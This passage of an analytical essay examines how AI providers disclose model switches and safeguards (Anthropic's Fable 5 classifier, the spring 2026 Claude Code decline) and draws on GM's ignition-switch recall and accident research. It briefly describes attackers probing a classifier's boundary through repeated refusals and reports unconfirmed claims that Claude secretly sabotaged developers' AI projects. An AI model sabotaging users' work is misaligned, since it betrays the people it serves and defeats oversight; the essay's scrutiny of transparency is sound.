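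The essay's main objection is that users can't report a hidden safeguard's false positives if they don't know about them. When a visible safeguard flags harmless work, users can complain, and Anthropic relies on these complaints. Its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that reports of wrongly blocked requests help the company narrow the safeguards. If the hidden safeguard had gradually expanded to cover more topics, users might have noticed Claude getting worse at some of them, but they could not have distinguished this from an ordinary decline in quality.

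Anthropic could have found some of its mistakes, because it keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to find false positives, and its staff could have reviewed a sample of flagged requests. But reviewers don't know what a request was for. An engineer who wants to make training cheaper at a rival company and a safety researcher who wants to train a small test model may write nearly the same request. The essayist had talked to friends in safety research, and almost none could say whether their own work would trigger the safeguard, so they hesitated to use Fable 5 at all.

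Later developments favor the visible version. Anthropic's current developer guide lists frontier LLM development as one of three categories with low volumes of false positives as of September 2026. Within about three months, then, Anthropic was reporting few false positives from a safeguard that users could see, although it measured this itself and the low volume may partly reflect how rarely people send such requests. Anthropic also found another way to discourage probing. It now charges customers for refused requests in these three categories, even if the refusal comes before any output, and says it does this to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. An attacker who needs thousands of refusals to find the edge of a classifier has to pay for all of them, and honest users still learn that the classifier has flagged their request.

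### Where the switch shows up

Anthropic now promises that its fallbacks are transparent, and it still uses the frontier LLM classifier, in visible form, on a later model, Opus 5.5. How much a user or developer sees depends on how they access Claude.

| Where | What happens to a flagged request | Where to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's apps | An Opus model answers | A notice in the conversation and a label on the reply |
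| Programming interface, by default | No model answers | The refusal reason, with a category such as `frontier_llm` |
| Programming interface, with fallback turned on | A fallback model answers | A marker in the response that names both models and the category |
| The same conversation, next turns | The fallback model answers directly, for up to about an hour | The model name and the usage record, with no marker |
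| Claude Code, as testers found it in June | Opus 4.8 answers | A separate log event |

At launch, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide on Anthropic's developer site, described one kind of retry as "invisible". If a classifier blocked a streamed answer before the first word, the stream began with the fallback model's reply. Developers could still find the switch in the usage record, which Bricken and colleagues recommended checking every time. In the current version, the stream begins with a marker in this case too, which gives the reason for the switch and names both models.

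The guide also warns developers about applications that run several agents at once. When a classifier blocks one agent, that agent moves to the fallback model while the others stay on Fable 5. The finished work can therefore contain text from two models, and a label naming only one model would be wrong for part of it.

These details had a large effect on published test results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a testing company, scored Fable 5 at 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions when it counted the answers that Opus 4.8 had supplied, and at 55.56% when it counted refusals as failures. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the safeguards intervened about 35% of the time. Claude Code passed 22.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% of those diverted to Opus 4.8. The testers could separate the two groups only because the software had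 logged each switch. The June 9 safeguard would have left them no log to search, and any loss of quality would have been attributed to Fable 5 itself.

Even a clear notice explains only part of what happened. It shows which model answered, and the API adds a policy area, although that field can be empty. It doesn't identify the passage that triggered the classifier, and that passage may not be in the user's message. On Opus 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe reads the model's activations on every request and sends anything it flags for a second check, so the initial flag may not correspond to a particular passage.

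Another safeguard limits what users can learn from the model itself. Anthropic's distillation classifiers block requests to repeat the model's internal reasoning word for word, because competitors could train on it. Anthropic says they don't block ordinary questions such as "why did you do that?" Users can therefore get the model's explanation of itself, but not the full reasoning they would need to check it. Developers can request a summary of that reasoning.

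### Asking ChatGPT which model is active

OpenAI had faced a similar choice in September 2025, when it began to route sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a different model. OpenAI meant the router to improve answers, whereas Anthropic's safeguard made them worse. According to Turley, users could find out about a switch by asking ChatGPT which model was active.

Unlike a notice, disclosure on request helps only users who already suspect a switch, and the commenter who was moved to Opus 4.8 would have had no reason to. The answer may also identify the wrong model. If ChatGPT chooses a model for each message, it also chooses one for the question "which model are you?" Someone who writes about a bereavement, finds the reply oddly formal and then asks this neutral question may get a truthful answer from the usual model, which did not write the formal reply. For the active model to say which model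 wrote the earlier reply, the harness would need to record the model behind each message and give it that record. A label on each reply, like the one in Claude's apps, avoids the problem.

### Accusations after the reversal

In November 2026, claims spread online that Claude was secretly sabotaging developers' AI projects. MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026) reports that Anthropic denied training Claude to do this and acknowledged that it had hidden the limits on Fable 5 in June. The claims remain unconfirmed. Models write bad code for many ordinary reasons, and a few memorable failures on AI projects would be enough to start such a rumor.

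The denial may well be true, but users can't verify it. A developer with a broken training script sees the same thing whether the model made a mistake or a hidden safeguard weakened its answer, and until June 2026 few people would have considered the second possibility. To find out which happened, somebody with access to Anthropic's systems would have to check which interventions were active on the disputed requests and rerun those requests without them. Users had faced similar uncertainty earlier in the year, when many complained that Claude Code was getting worse, though in that case Anthropic had not meant to weaken anything.

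## Claude Code in spring 2026: three changes that looked like one decline

From early March 2026, developers complained that Claude Code had become forgetful and careless. Anthropic's April 23 postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, attributed the problems to three separate changes. Anthropic had lowered the model's default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that discarded its earlier reasoning, and limited the length of its messages. The model's weights and the API stayed the same. The faults were in the product around the model, so the same model could do worse in Claude Code than elsewhere.

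A setting called effort controls how much the model reasons. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, the default was high, and the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks, so Anthropic made it the default on March 4. In a release note, Anthropic called it "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness". A dialog in the product explained the change and users could switch back, but most never did, and users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7 and now calls it the wrong tradeoff.

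Anthropic added the length limit to the system prompt on April 16 with Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy. It allowed at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit on April 20.

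Removing the line tests the cause directly, but the published result is limited evidence. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or give its margin of error, and anyone who tests many lines on many evaluations will see some scores fall by chance. Scores fell for both models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Earlier tests missed the drop, which isn't surprising given its size. If 3% means three percentage points and a model solves 70% of its tasks, engineers need about 1,900 tasks for each version of the prompt before such a drop reaches two standard errors. They can use fewer if they compare both versions on the same tasks.

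### How the model lost its reasons

Claude Code normally includes the model's earlier reasoning in the history it sends with each request, which keeps the reasons for earlier edits available to the model. Anthropic's servers cache input they have already processed, making the next request cheaper and faster, but they delete the cached copy after a period of inactivity. A user who then returns to a long conversation is charged for processing all of it again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* cites an extreme case from Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, in which one message sent after an hour's break, with 900,000 tokens of history, could consume a significant share of the user's limit.

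On March 26 Anthropic tried to reduce this cost by leaving out old reasoning when a user came back. An invented session shows what happened instead:

1. A developer asks Claude to reorganize some payment code. The model reasons that it should keep one old function because a nightly job still calls it, and starts editing other files.
2. The developer goes to lunch for 90 minutes, and the server deletes the cached conversation.
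3. The developer types "continue". Claude Code instructs the API to keep only the most recent block of reasoning and discard the older ones. Anthropic intended this to happen once.
4. Because of the bug, Claude Code repeats the instruction with every later request. The model reasons about its next steps, and on the following turns the API discards that reasoning too.
5. The developer sends a message while Claude is in the middle of using a tool. This counts as a new turn, so the model loses even the reasoning behind the work in progress.

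The model's context still contains its edits and the results of its tool calls, but no record that it kept the old function on purpose, so it may delete the function as unused. If the developer asks why it left the function alone earlier, the model can only guess from the code, as a stranger would. Users described the results as forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

Anthropic places the bug at the intersection of Claude Code's context management, the API and the model's extended reasoning. But the mistake itself was in Claude Code alone, which kept sending an instruction it should have sent once. The API followed the instruction and the model worked from the input it received, so an engineer who examined only one of these two would have found it working correctly.

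The bug is probably also why some users' limits ran out faster than expected. A cache helps only if the start of a new request matches the stored one, and deleting reasoning from the history breaks the match. Anthropic believes the resulting cache misses used up the limits. Someone investigating the forgetfulness had little reason to connect it with usage limits.

### Contradictory reports

According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), the return to high effort on April 7, the date given in the postmortem, covered only Team and Enterprise plans and customers who used an API key or a cloud platform. Subscribers on the individual Pro and Max plans stayed at medium effort until version 2.1.117, which ClaudeKit's *Claude Code 2.1.117* (2026) dates to April 22. That was two days after the date by which Anthropic says it had resolved all three issues.

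| Dates in 2026 | Medium effort by default | Reasoning bug | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4–25 | Yes | No | No |
| March 26–April 6 | Yes | After an hour's break | No |
| April 7–9 | Pro and Max plans | After an hour's break | No |
| April 10–15 | Pro and Max plans | No | No |
| April 16–19 | Pro and Max plans, older models | No | Yes |
| April 20–21 | Pro and Max plans, older models | No | No |

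A user's experience therefore depended on the date, their plan, the model and whether they had taken a break. A Max subscriber who set effort back to high on April 1 would still have found Claude forgetful in any session resumed after lunch, and might reasonably have concluded that effort was not the problem. A colleague who made the same change but opened a new session for every task could have seen an improvement. The two would have disagreed about whether effort mattered, even though both had correctly tested a real cause.

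Anthropic began investigating in early March but could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Its engineers then had trouble reproducing the reasoning bug because of two unrelated experiments. One concerned message queuing and ran only on internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. Human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and everyday use by Anthropic's staff had not caught it earlier. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week, and Anthropic released the fix on April 10.

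Anthropic calls idle sessions a corner case. That may be accurate for its tests, but Willison (2026) counted 11 sessions left open and estimated that he spends more time in such "stale" sessions than in new ones. Anthropic has not published how many sessions the bug affected.

### Two attempts to explain the decline in April

By early April, an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files and 234,760 tool calls was circulating. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, attributes it to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. According to the analysis, Claude began reading less of the surrounding code before editing files in late February. The analysis linked this change to shallower reasoning. In a copy titled *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026) notes that Claude had produced the analysis and had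 also deleted most of the January logs, which weakens the baseline.

Cherny replied on Hacker News, a technology forum, pointing out that a February update had hidden the model's reasoning from users. The logs no longer contained it, so Claude might have mistaken hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. This is a good objection to any measure of reasoning taken from the logs, but it doesn't explain the change in how much code Claude read before editing, because the logs still recorded those tool calls. Cherny named two changes that could have had a real effect: medium effort, and "adaptive thinking", introduced on February 9, which lets the model decide how long to reason. He did not mention the reasoning bug, which was active at the time.

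About five hours later, Cherny had read five transcripts from a user whose sessions had run at high effort throughout. The model had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected adaptive thinking and suggested turning it off. One user then reported a huge improvement, but another got similarly poor results, so the suspicion remains unproven.

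The postmortem leaves out adaptive thinking. InfoQ finds that the symptoms in Laurenzo's analysis align closely with Anthropic's three causes, but the decline she reported began in February, before any of the three changes. Adaptive thinking could account for the early part, as could a change in her team's work. Users can't determine the cause from their own records. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna found that his local logs contained an encrypted signature in place of the reasoning, and that Anthropic holds the key.

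### A newer model reviews the old code

During the investigation, Anthropic ran its automated Code Review tool on the code changes that had introduced the reasoning bug. With access to the other code repositories needed to understand the changes, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic is now adding support for more repositories to the tool.

This back-test shows that the code contained enough evidence to reveal the bug without any user complaints. It is weaker evidence about how well such reviews would work in practice, because engineers who pick out the faulty change and supply the relevant repositories have already done much of the diagnosis. In an ordinary week, nobody knows which change is faulty or which other code matters.

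Anthropic also doesn't report how many times it ran the test or how often Opus 4.7 raises false alarms. A single success doesn't show whether the false-alarm rate is low enough for the model to be useful as a reviewer. Suppose one code change in 1,000 contains a bug like this one, and Opus 4.7 always catches it but also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless changes. It would issue about 51 warnings for every real bug, and engineers would soon stop reading them. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about half the warnings would be right, and the model would be very useful.

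The test also does not separate the effect of the better model from that of the additional code. To do that, Anthropic would need to run each model several times with the additional repositories and several times without them. Its decision to add repositories suggests that they helped, but Anthropic has published only this comparison.

### The faults of 2025 and the limits of privacy

Anthropic had published a similar account of different faults seven months earlier. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models, which overlapped in August and early September 2025.

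From August 5, a routing error sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4, initially 0.8%, to servers configured for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share of misrouted requests, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a bad conversation from start to finish while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message.

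On August 25, a configuration error on servers with Google's TPU chips began to corrupt some output, putting Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and obvious syntax errors in code.

The compiler fault was the hardest to find. Before choosing each token, the system ranks the candidates by probability. On TPUs it used a fast approximate method for this, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. A workaround written in December 2024 for a related problem had happened to hide the fault, and engineers removed it in late August because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. The fault then appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could fail once and work the next time, so rerunning a request with one thing changed showed little about the effect of that change.

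Anthropic became less certain about this fault as it learned more. On September 9, Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), listed Sonnet 4 among the models affected by a second bug. In the postmortem eight days later, Anthropic confirmed the compiler fault only for Haiku 3.5. It had failed to reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 and had withdrawn the code there as a precaution.

Evaluations missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also limit when its engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers could not inspect many of the failures they needed to reproduce. Submitted conversations are a skewed sample because they come from people who noticed something wrong. This makes it hard to tell how common a fault is or what distinguishes bad sessions from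 good ones.

Engineers can find some faults without reading conversations. Cherny used automatically collected usage data to confirm that the complaining user's sessions had run at high effort. A count of the reasoning blocks in each request would have revealed the March 2026 bug, because the count fell suddenly after a break. A program can search English answers for Thai characters, and Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. Counts are much less useful when a user complains that Claude misunderstood a particular codebase. An engineer then has to read the conversation, which requires the user's permission, and the user's employer may not want them to give it.

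### Anthropic as the explainer

Anthropic was better placed than anyone else to explain these failures, but it still needed users to tell it that something was wrong. In its 2026 postmortem, it credits people who submitted feedback or posted reproducible examples with making the diagnosis possible, and it had thanked users in similar terms in 2025. After the 2025 faults, it promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Those evaluations may have helped it rule out the servers immediately in 2026, but the new faults were in the harness.

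The company also decided when to explain and how much. The postmortem appeared about seven weeks after the first change, as Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, observed in a quote published by LeadDev. The April 10 release notes list dozens of fixes, but none clearly describes the reasoning bug, so a user whose sessions improved that day had no explanation for another 13 days. InfoQ also mentions a complaint, which the postmortem doesn't address, that Claude Code hands some subtasks to the cheaper Haiku model and that users can see this only in detailed logs.

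The size of the decline is still unclear. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% fall in code quality. Anthropic's 3% figure covers only the length limit, and Anthropic gives no figure for the effort setting or the reasoning bug. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks and the much older Opus 4.1 in 51%. Those tests compare models, so they don't measure whether Claude Code declined in March.

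Anthropic's statement that it "never intentionally degrade[s]" its models is compatible with the effort change if "models" means the weights. But users pay for the whole system, and Anthropic had knowingly accepted slightly less intelligence in exchange for speed. It was open about that choice, whereas seven weeks later it hid a safeguard in Fable 5.

Many users suspected that Anthropic was motivated by a shortage of computing power. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but maintained that the problems in Claude Code had specific technical causes. Both can be true, because the bug explains why Claude forgot its reasons but not why Anthropic wanted to shorten those requests. Its stated aim was to save users time and money, though shorter requests also save Anthropic computing power. Nobody can learn by rerunning the software how much that saving mattered to the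 people who approved the change. Their messages and meeting notes might show it, but Anthropic has not published them.

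## General Motors' ignition switch: what research on organizations says about divided knowledge

Anthropic has not published its internal messages about Claude Code, but General Motors (GM) gave an investigator nearly everything. In March 2014, GM hired a lawyer, Valukas, to find out why it had taken more than a decade to recall small cars with a dangerous ignition switch. He told a Senate committee in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014) that his team had interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents. Prosecutors later wrote a detailed statement of facts, attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015), and GM admitted that it was accurate.

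In these cars, a spring and a small plunger hold the ignition key in the "run" position. GM's specification required at least 15 newton-centimeters of torque to turn the key out of that position, about what a 300-gram weight exerts at the end of a five-centimeter lever. The supplier's tests in 2001 and early 2002 showed that the switch took less torque than that. The GM engineer responsible, who called it "the switch from hell", approved it anyway. The switch went on sale in the Saturn Ion in 2002 and the Chevrolet Cobalt in 2004.

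A heavy key ring or the driver's knee could turn the key while the car was moving. The engine then stopped and the driver lost power steering and power brakes. The airbag control module also lost power, so the airbags might not inflate in a crash.

### What each group knew

Customers, journalists and GM's own test drivers soon reported stalling. GM's engineers understood the cause but treated the stalling as an inconvenience, not a safety problem, so committees weighed each fix against its cost. They rejected several, including a better switch, as not "an acceptable business case". One manager on the Cobalt argued that losing power steering and brakes was dangerous and that GM should fix the switch whatever it cost. He wasn't thinking of the airbags either, and his colleagues overruled him.

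According to *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company Regarding Ignition Switch* (Valukas, 2014), GM had a committee that included engineers from across the vehicle's systems because they were supposed to recognize when a problem in one system affected another. A presentation to the committee in March 2005 listed two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch. Yet some GM employees had understood since at least 2001 that turning the ignition off disables the airbags.

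In April 2006, the engineer who had approved the switch authorized a stronger one with a longer plunger and directed that it keep the old part number. Nobody could tell the two apart without opening them. Later investigators noticed that the airbag failures occurred in early Cobalts but not in later ones. Because the part number had not changed, they wrongly assumed that all the cars had the same switch, which would have meant that a weak switch could not explain the difference.

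According to the prosecutors' statement, GM had documented the engineer's change internally, other engineers knew about it, and somebody mentioned the stronger plunger in a March 2007 note during an inquiry into a different problem with the Ion. This contradicts Fortune (2014), which wrote that the engineer arranged the change "unbeknownst to anybody else at GM".

| Who | What they had | What was missing |
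|---|---|---|
| Engineers handling the stalling, 2004–05 | The weak switch and the loss of power | The effect on the airbags |
| A Wisconsin police officer and Indiana University, 2007 | A fatal crash in which the key position explained the airbag failure | Any role in GM's recall process |
| GM's airbag engineer, 2007–11 | A list of crashes, many with the power recorded as off or in accessory mode | The weak switch as the reason |
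| GM's investigators, May 2012 | Torque measurements: most early cars failed, later ones passed | The change of 2006 |
| A dead driver's family and their expert, April 2013 | Switches from an early and a later Cobalt | GM's records of the change |

The investigators got their measurements partly by luck. In March 2012 a group from GM went to a salvage yard to look for an electrical fault, and one engineer noticed how easily a key turned. A colleague bought scales for weighing fish at a tackle shop to measure the force. Another member of the group then found the old complaints and the service bulletin GM had sent to dealers in 2005, and the next day reported the switch as a probable cause. When an investigator asked the switch engineer what might have changed between early and late cars, the engineer said that nothing relevant had changed.

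The family's expert found the change without relying on the engineer's memory or the part number. At a hearing recorded in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014), Representative Tim Murphy said the expert "simply took two ignition switches apart and compared them". On April 29, 2013, the family's lawyer showed the engineer x-rays of two plungers of visibly different lengths, but the engineer still denied knowing of a change. The next day he took two switches apart himself and saw the difference.

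### The last twenty months

According to the *Consent Order* (2014) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), GM began the recall on February 7, 2014, and by the end of March had expanded it to 2,190,934 vehicles in the United States. When the recall began, some of GM's staff had known for about 20 months that the switch could disable the airbags. GM should have notified NHTSA within five working days. GM agreed to forfeit $900 million, and prosecutors deferred criminal charges of concealing the defect and of wire fraud.

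Ignorance therefore explains much of the delay before 2012, but not what came after. There had been deliberate concealment before 2012 too. GM's first notice to dealers, in February 2005, used the word "stall", but a senior manager kept the word out of the replacement bulletin to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. A dealer who searched for "stall" would not have found that bulletin. Over nine years, only about 430 customers received the small key insert the bulletin recommended.

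The final delay happened partly because GM's staff wanted a complete explanation of the failure. They wanted to be able to give NHTSA a "complete root cause", including why later cars were unaffected. They also wanted to have an affordable remedy and enough parts ready. But a recall needed only the finding that the weak switches in early cars could disable the airbags. NHTSA's order now forbids GM from postponing a recall meeting on the grounds that it has not identified the precise cause.

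The number of deaths is uncertain. CNN (2015) reports that GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries and paid $594.5 million. Insurance Journal (2015) puts the accepted claims at under 10% of the 4,343 submitted. Autoblog (2015) notes that the fund made no technical evaluations and did not consider whether drivers were negligent. Drunk driving, an unworn seatbelt or another factor may have contributed in 61% of the eligible claims. GM acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have kept the airbags from inflating. Nobody can be sure about some crashes because the Ion's airbag module stopped recording when it lost power. The Cobalt's module recorded the switch's position, so investigators could at least see that the power was off.

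Valukas's investigation had limits despite his access. He chaired the law firm that served as GM's outside counsel, and he later represented GM in the settlement with prosecutors (Insurance Journal, 2014). The Center for Auto Safety (2014), an advocacy group, called his report in effect a defense against criminal charges and accused him of leaving out evidence that GM's top managers regarded stalling as a safety defect. His report also did not include emails with the switch supplier that Insurance Journal (2014) reported on that November, though he said they did not change his conclusions. In Murphy's summary, Valukas found incompetence and neglect rather than a cover-up, but prosecutors described a scheme to conceal the defect.

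### Facts that stay apart

The sociologist Barry Turner had described much of this pattern in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), a study of 84 British accident reports. Turner found that disasters usually have a long "incubation period", in which events that contradict people's beliefs about a hazard accumulate without anyone connecting them. People may misread the events, focus on a different problem they understand better, or dismiss warnings from outsiders.

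One of Turner's cases was the 1968 collision at Hixon, England, where an express train hit a road transporter carrying a 120-ton transformer across the track. The automatic barriers gave 24 seconds' warning, but the transporter needed about a minute to cross. Railway staff knew how the barriers worked, and the haulage company knew how slow its vehicles were. More than a year earlier, the company had written to British Railways after a near miss at another crossing and received a dismissive reply.

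At GM, the stalling drew attention away from the airbags, and the search for an electrical fault later drew it away from the weak spring. Outsiders had connected the switch with the airbags by 2007. But Turner studied only organizations that had suffered disasters. Scattered warnings and dismissive letters are surely common in organizations that never suffer one, so his cases can't show how well such signs predict disaster. GM also had many other possible defects to investigate. By mid-June 2014, under heavy scrutiny, it had announced 44 recalls for the year, covering more than 20 million vehicles.

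Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) explains why capable people who follow the rules can fail to learn what they need to know. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in the cold, and all seven astronauts died. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against launching in such cold. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the objection. The senior NASA officials who approved the launch never heard about the argument.

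Vaughan calls part of the explanation structural secrecy. In a large organization, specialists understand only their own part of the work. Each level of management condenses what it passes upward, and officials who receive a conclusion can't see the doubts behind it, even when nobody is hiding them. In Vaughan's account, the managers who did not report the argument were following NASA's procedures, which did not require them to pass up concerns resolved at their level. Regulators are in a similar position because they rely on information from the organizations they regulate. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. auto safety agency admits flaws, starts reforms after GM case* (2015), NHTSA acknowledged that its staff had not understood airbag technology and had failed to challenge what GM told them.

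A summary can also mislead when all its numbers are correct. In November 2013 GM showed NHTSA a graph in which the average time from identifying a problem to completing a recall fell from 160 days in 2008 to 84 in 2012. That average did not include the ignition switch because GM had not yet recalled the cars.

Vaughan's other main idea, the normalization of deviance, concerns facts that people do have. NASA's engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights, analyzed each case and accepted the risk, until damage that had once alarmed them became routine. Stalling came to seem routine at GM in a similar way. Both ideas concern failures without bad intent, but not everyone involved with Challenger agreed that intent mattered so little. Allan McDonald, who refused to sign Thiokol's launch recommendation, gave much more weight to pressure from NASA's managers in *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings*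 (2009). The removal of the word "stall" at GM is a clearer exception, since the manager who removed it didn't want the regulator to notice.

### Whether organizations can prevent such accidents

Charles Perrow, another sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one event follows another before anyone can intervene. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel indicated that it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, so operators who trusted it did not realize that the reactor was losing cooling water.

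The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of systems. A car with 30 systems has 435 pairs that might affect each other, and one with 60 has 1,770. Adding a safety device, such as the output filter in the refund example, also adds interactions.

Perrow's theory fits GM less well than Turner's does. The crash was fast, but GM then had years to act. A single connection linked the ignition to the airbags, and some employees already understood it. Perrow distinguished accidents caused by unforeseen interactions from ordinary component failures, and a spring that doesn't meet its specification looks more like a component failure.

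In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley began studying organizations that did dangerous work with remarkably few accidents, among them aircraft carriers, air traffic control and an electricity company with a nuclear plant. Perrow thought no organization could both let people on the spot improvise, as complex systems require, and maintain the central control and quick obedience that tightly coupled systems require. The researchers found that carriers switch between the two. Rank decides in routine work, but during flight operations even the most junior sailor on deck can and must stop a landing that looks unsafe. In a story often cited in this research, a sailor on the USS Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on the flight deck. Officers diverted airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found it, and the next day they commended the sailor in a ceremony.

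Perrow thought organizations learn much less than the Berkeley group hoped, because leaders often put other goals ahead of safety and people hide mistakes or disagree about what caused them. He drew on Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which documented near-accidents with American nuclear weapons in organizations that seemed to have every reason to be careful. He also thought some of the group's examples had more slack than they seemed to, since a carrier can send its planes elsewhere, as it did when the sailor lost the tool. La Porte and Rochlin replied that they had never claimed such organizations were immune to accidents, only that some did much better than Perrow's theory would predict.

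The evidence cannot settle this, because an organization with a long safe record may still have a disaster, and better management might have prevented the disasters that did happen. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2004), Karen Marais, Nicolas Dulac and Nancy Leveson criticized both sides for vague definitions and pointed out that designers can reduce coupling. Air traffic control, for instance, is safe partly because it keeps planes far apart.

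A carrier's crew also gets feedback from every landing. GM had 15 acknowledged deaths among well over a million cars in a decade, so its staff had fewer chances to learn from experience and more reason to take each crash seriously.

### What more sharing does

After the recall, GM appointed a vice president for vehicle safety, hired 35 more investigators and started a program encouraging employees to report hazards. NHTSA's order requires GM to improve information-sharing "across functional areas and disciplines", and the settlement with prosecutors put its sharing of engineering data under an independent monitor, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2015). GM made these changes at the same time, so even if there were a marked improvement, we could not tell how much the information-sharing contributed.

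The evidence from experiments on small groups is clearer. In a "hidden profile" task, each member of a group gets some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has, and the group can identify the best option only by combining them. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) analyzed 65 such studies with 3,189 groups. Groups whose facts were divided were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had every fact. They mostly discussed what everyone already knew.

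Bringing the right people together is therefore not enough, as a meeting at GM on July 27, 2011, shows. The airbag engineer presented photographs of crashes and noted that the power had often been off or in accessory mode. The listeners included the senior manager who had test-driven a Cobalt in June 2005 and found that a knee could turn the key, and a lawyer who had approved GM's public statement about the problem that summer. Some people in the room now knew both halves of the explanation, but nobody at GM connected them for another eight months.

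GM's last 20 months before the recall also suggest that information doesn't help much when nobody has to act on it, since people who had the essential facts still did not begin a recall. Time describes a habit called the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan and then did nothing.

Sharing information also causes problems. NASA's managers had more documents than they could read, and a warning among thousands of routine pages is easy to miss. People also behave differently when others can watch them. Ethan Bernstein's *The Transparency Paradox* (2012) describes an experiment at a mobile-phone factory in China, where hiding some production lines behind curtains raised their output by 10 to 15%. The workers had known better ways of doing the job, but concealed them when managers were watching. Anything an employee writes down can also reach a court, which gives a company a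 reason to discourage frank writing. GM's training had evidently discouraged it to some extent, because NHTSA required the company to disavow statements "diluting the safety message".

Language models have a similar overload problem. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) found that models of the time used information less reliably in the middle of a long input than at either end. In the worst case, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered less accurately with the relevant document in its input than with no documents at all. Newer models handle long inputs much better, but a developer who gives the refund assistant a whole trace should still test whether the explanations improve.

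### The car, the company and the AI pipeline

An AI pipeline resembles both the car and the company, but it is more like the car. GM's airbag module, like the shop's filter, could act only on the information it received. The people who build the pipeline are like GM's staff, so the research on organizations applies directly to them.

Employees can notice things that nobody assigned them to look for. The group at the salvage yard was looking for an electrical fault when one of them felt that a key was loose. A simple filter cannot do this. Its developers can add an alarm for whenever it deletes a warning, but only if they foresee that such deletions might matter. A language model is somewhere between an employee and a filter. The refund assistant identified that refurbished goods might have different terms, but the system let it raise this only with the customer.

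Being able to interview people is a weaker advantage than it seems. The switch engineer gave false answers about the central fact, and Valukas's team had to check what employees said against documents and other witnesses. A filter cannot be interviewed, but it has no motive to mislead investigators, and an engineer can run a copy of it on the same input and watch what it does. Nobody can rerun GM's 2005 meetings with one more fact available to see whether the engineers would have chosen differently.

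Software also offers a remedy for the unchanged part number. Instead of relying on a person to assign a new identifier, a program can calculate one, called a hash, from the contents of a file. Changing a single letter of a prompt gives a different hash. If the trace includes hashes of the prompts, filter rules and settings, engineers can see that something changed even if everyone has forgotten it, though they still have to find out whether the change mattered. A developer who rents a model from another company can't hash the files on the provider's side, and a product's behavior can change there while its name stays the same, as with Claude Code.

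Researchers who apply these theories to AI disagree about how much such measures can achieve. *Regulating for "Normal AI Accidents"* (Maas, 2018) draws on Perrow to argue that AI systems are prone to accidents caused by unforeseen interactions, and that putting a human in charge may not prevent them. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) predicts that AI systems will become more tightly coupled as algorithms interact directly, and describes such an accident as only a matter of time.

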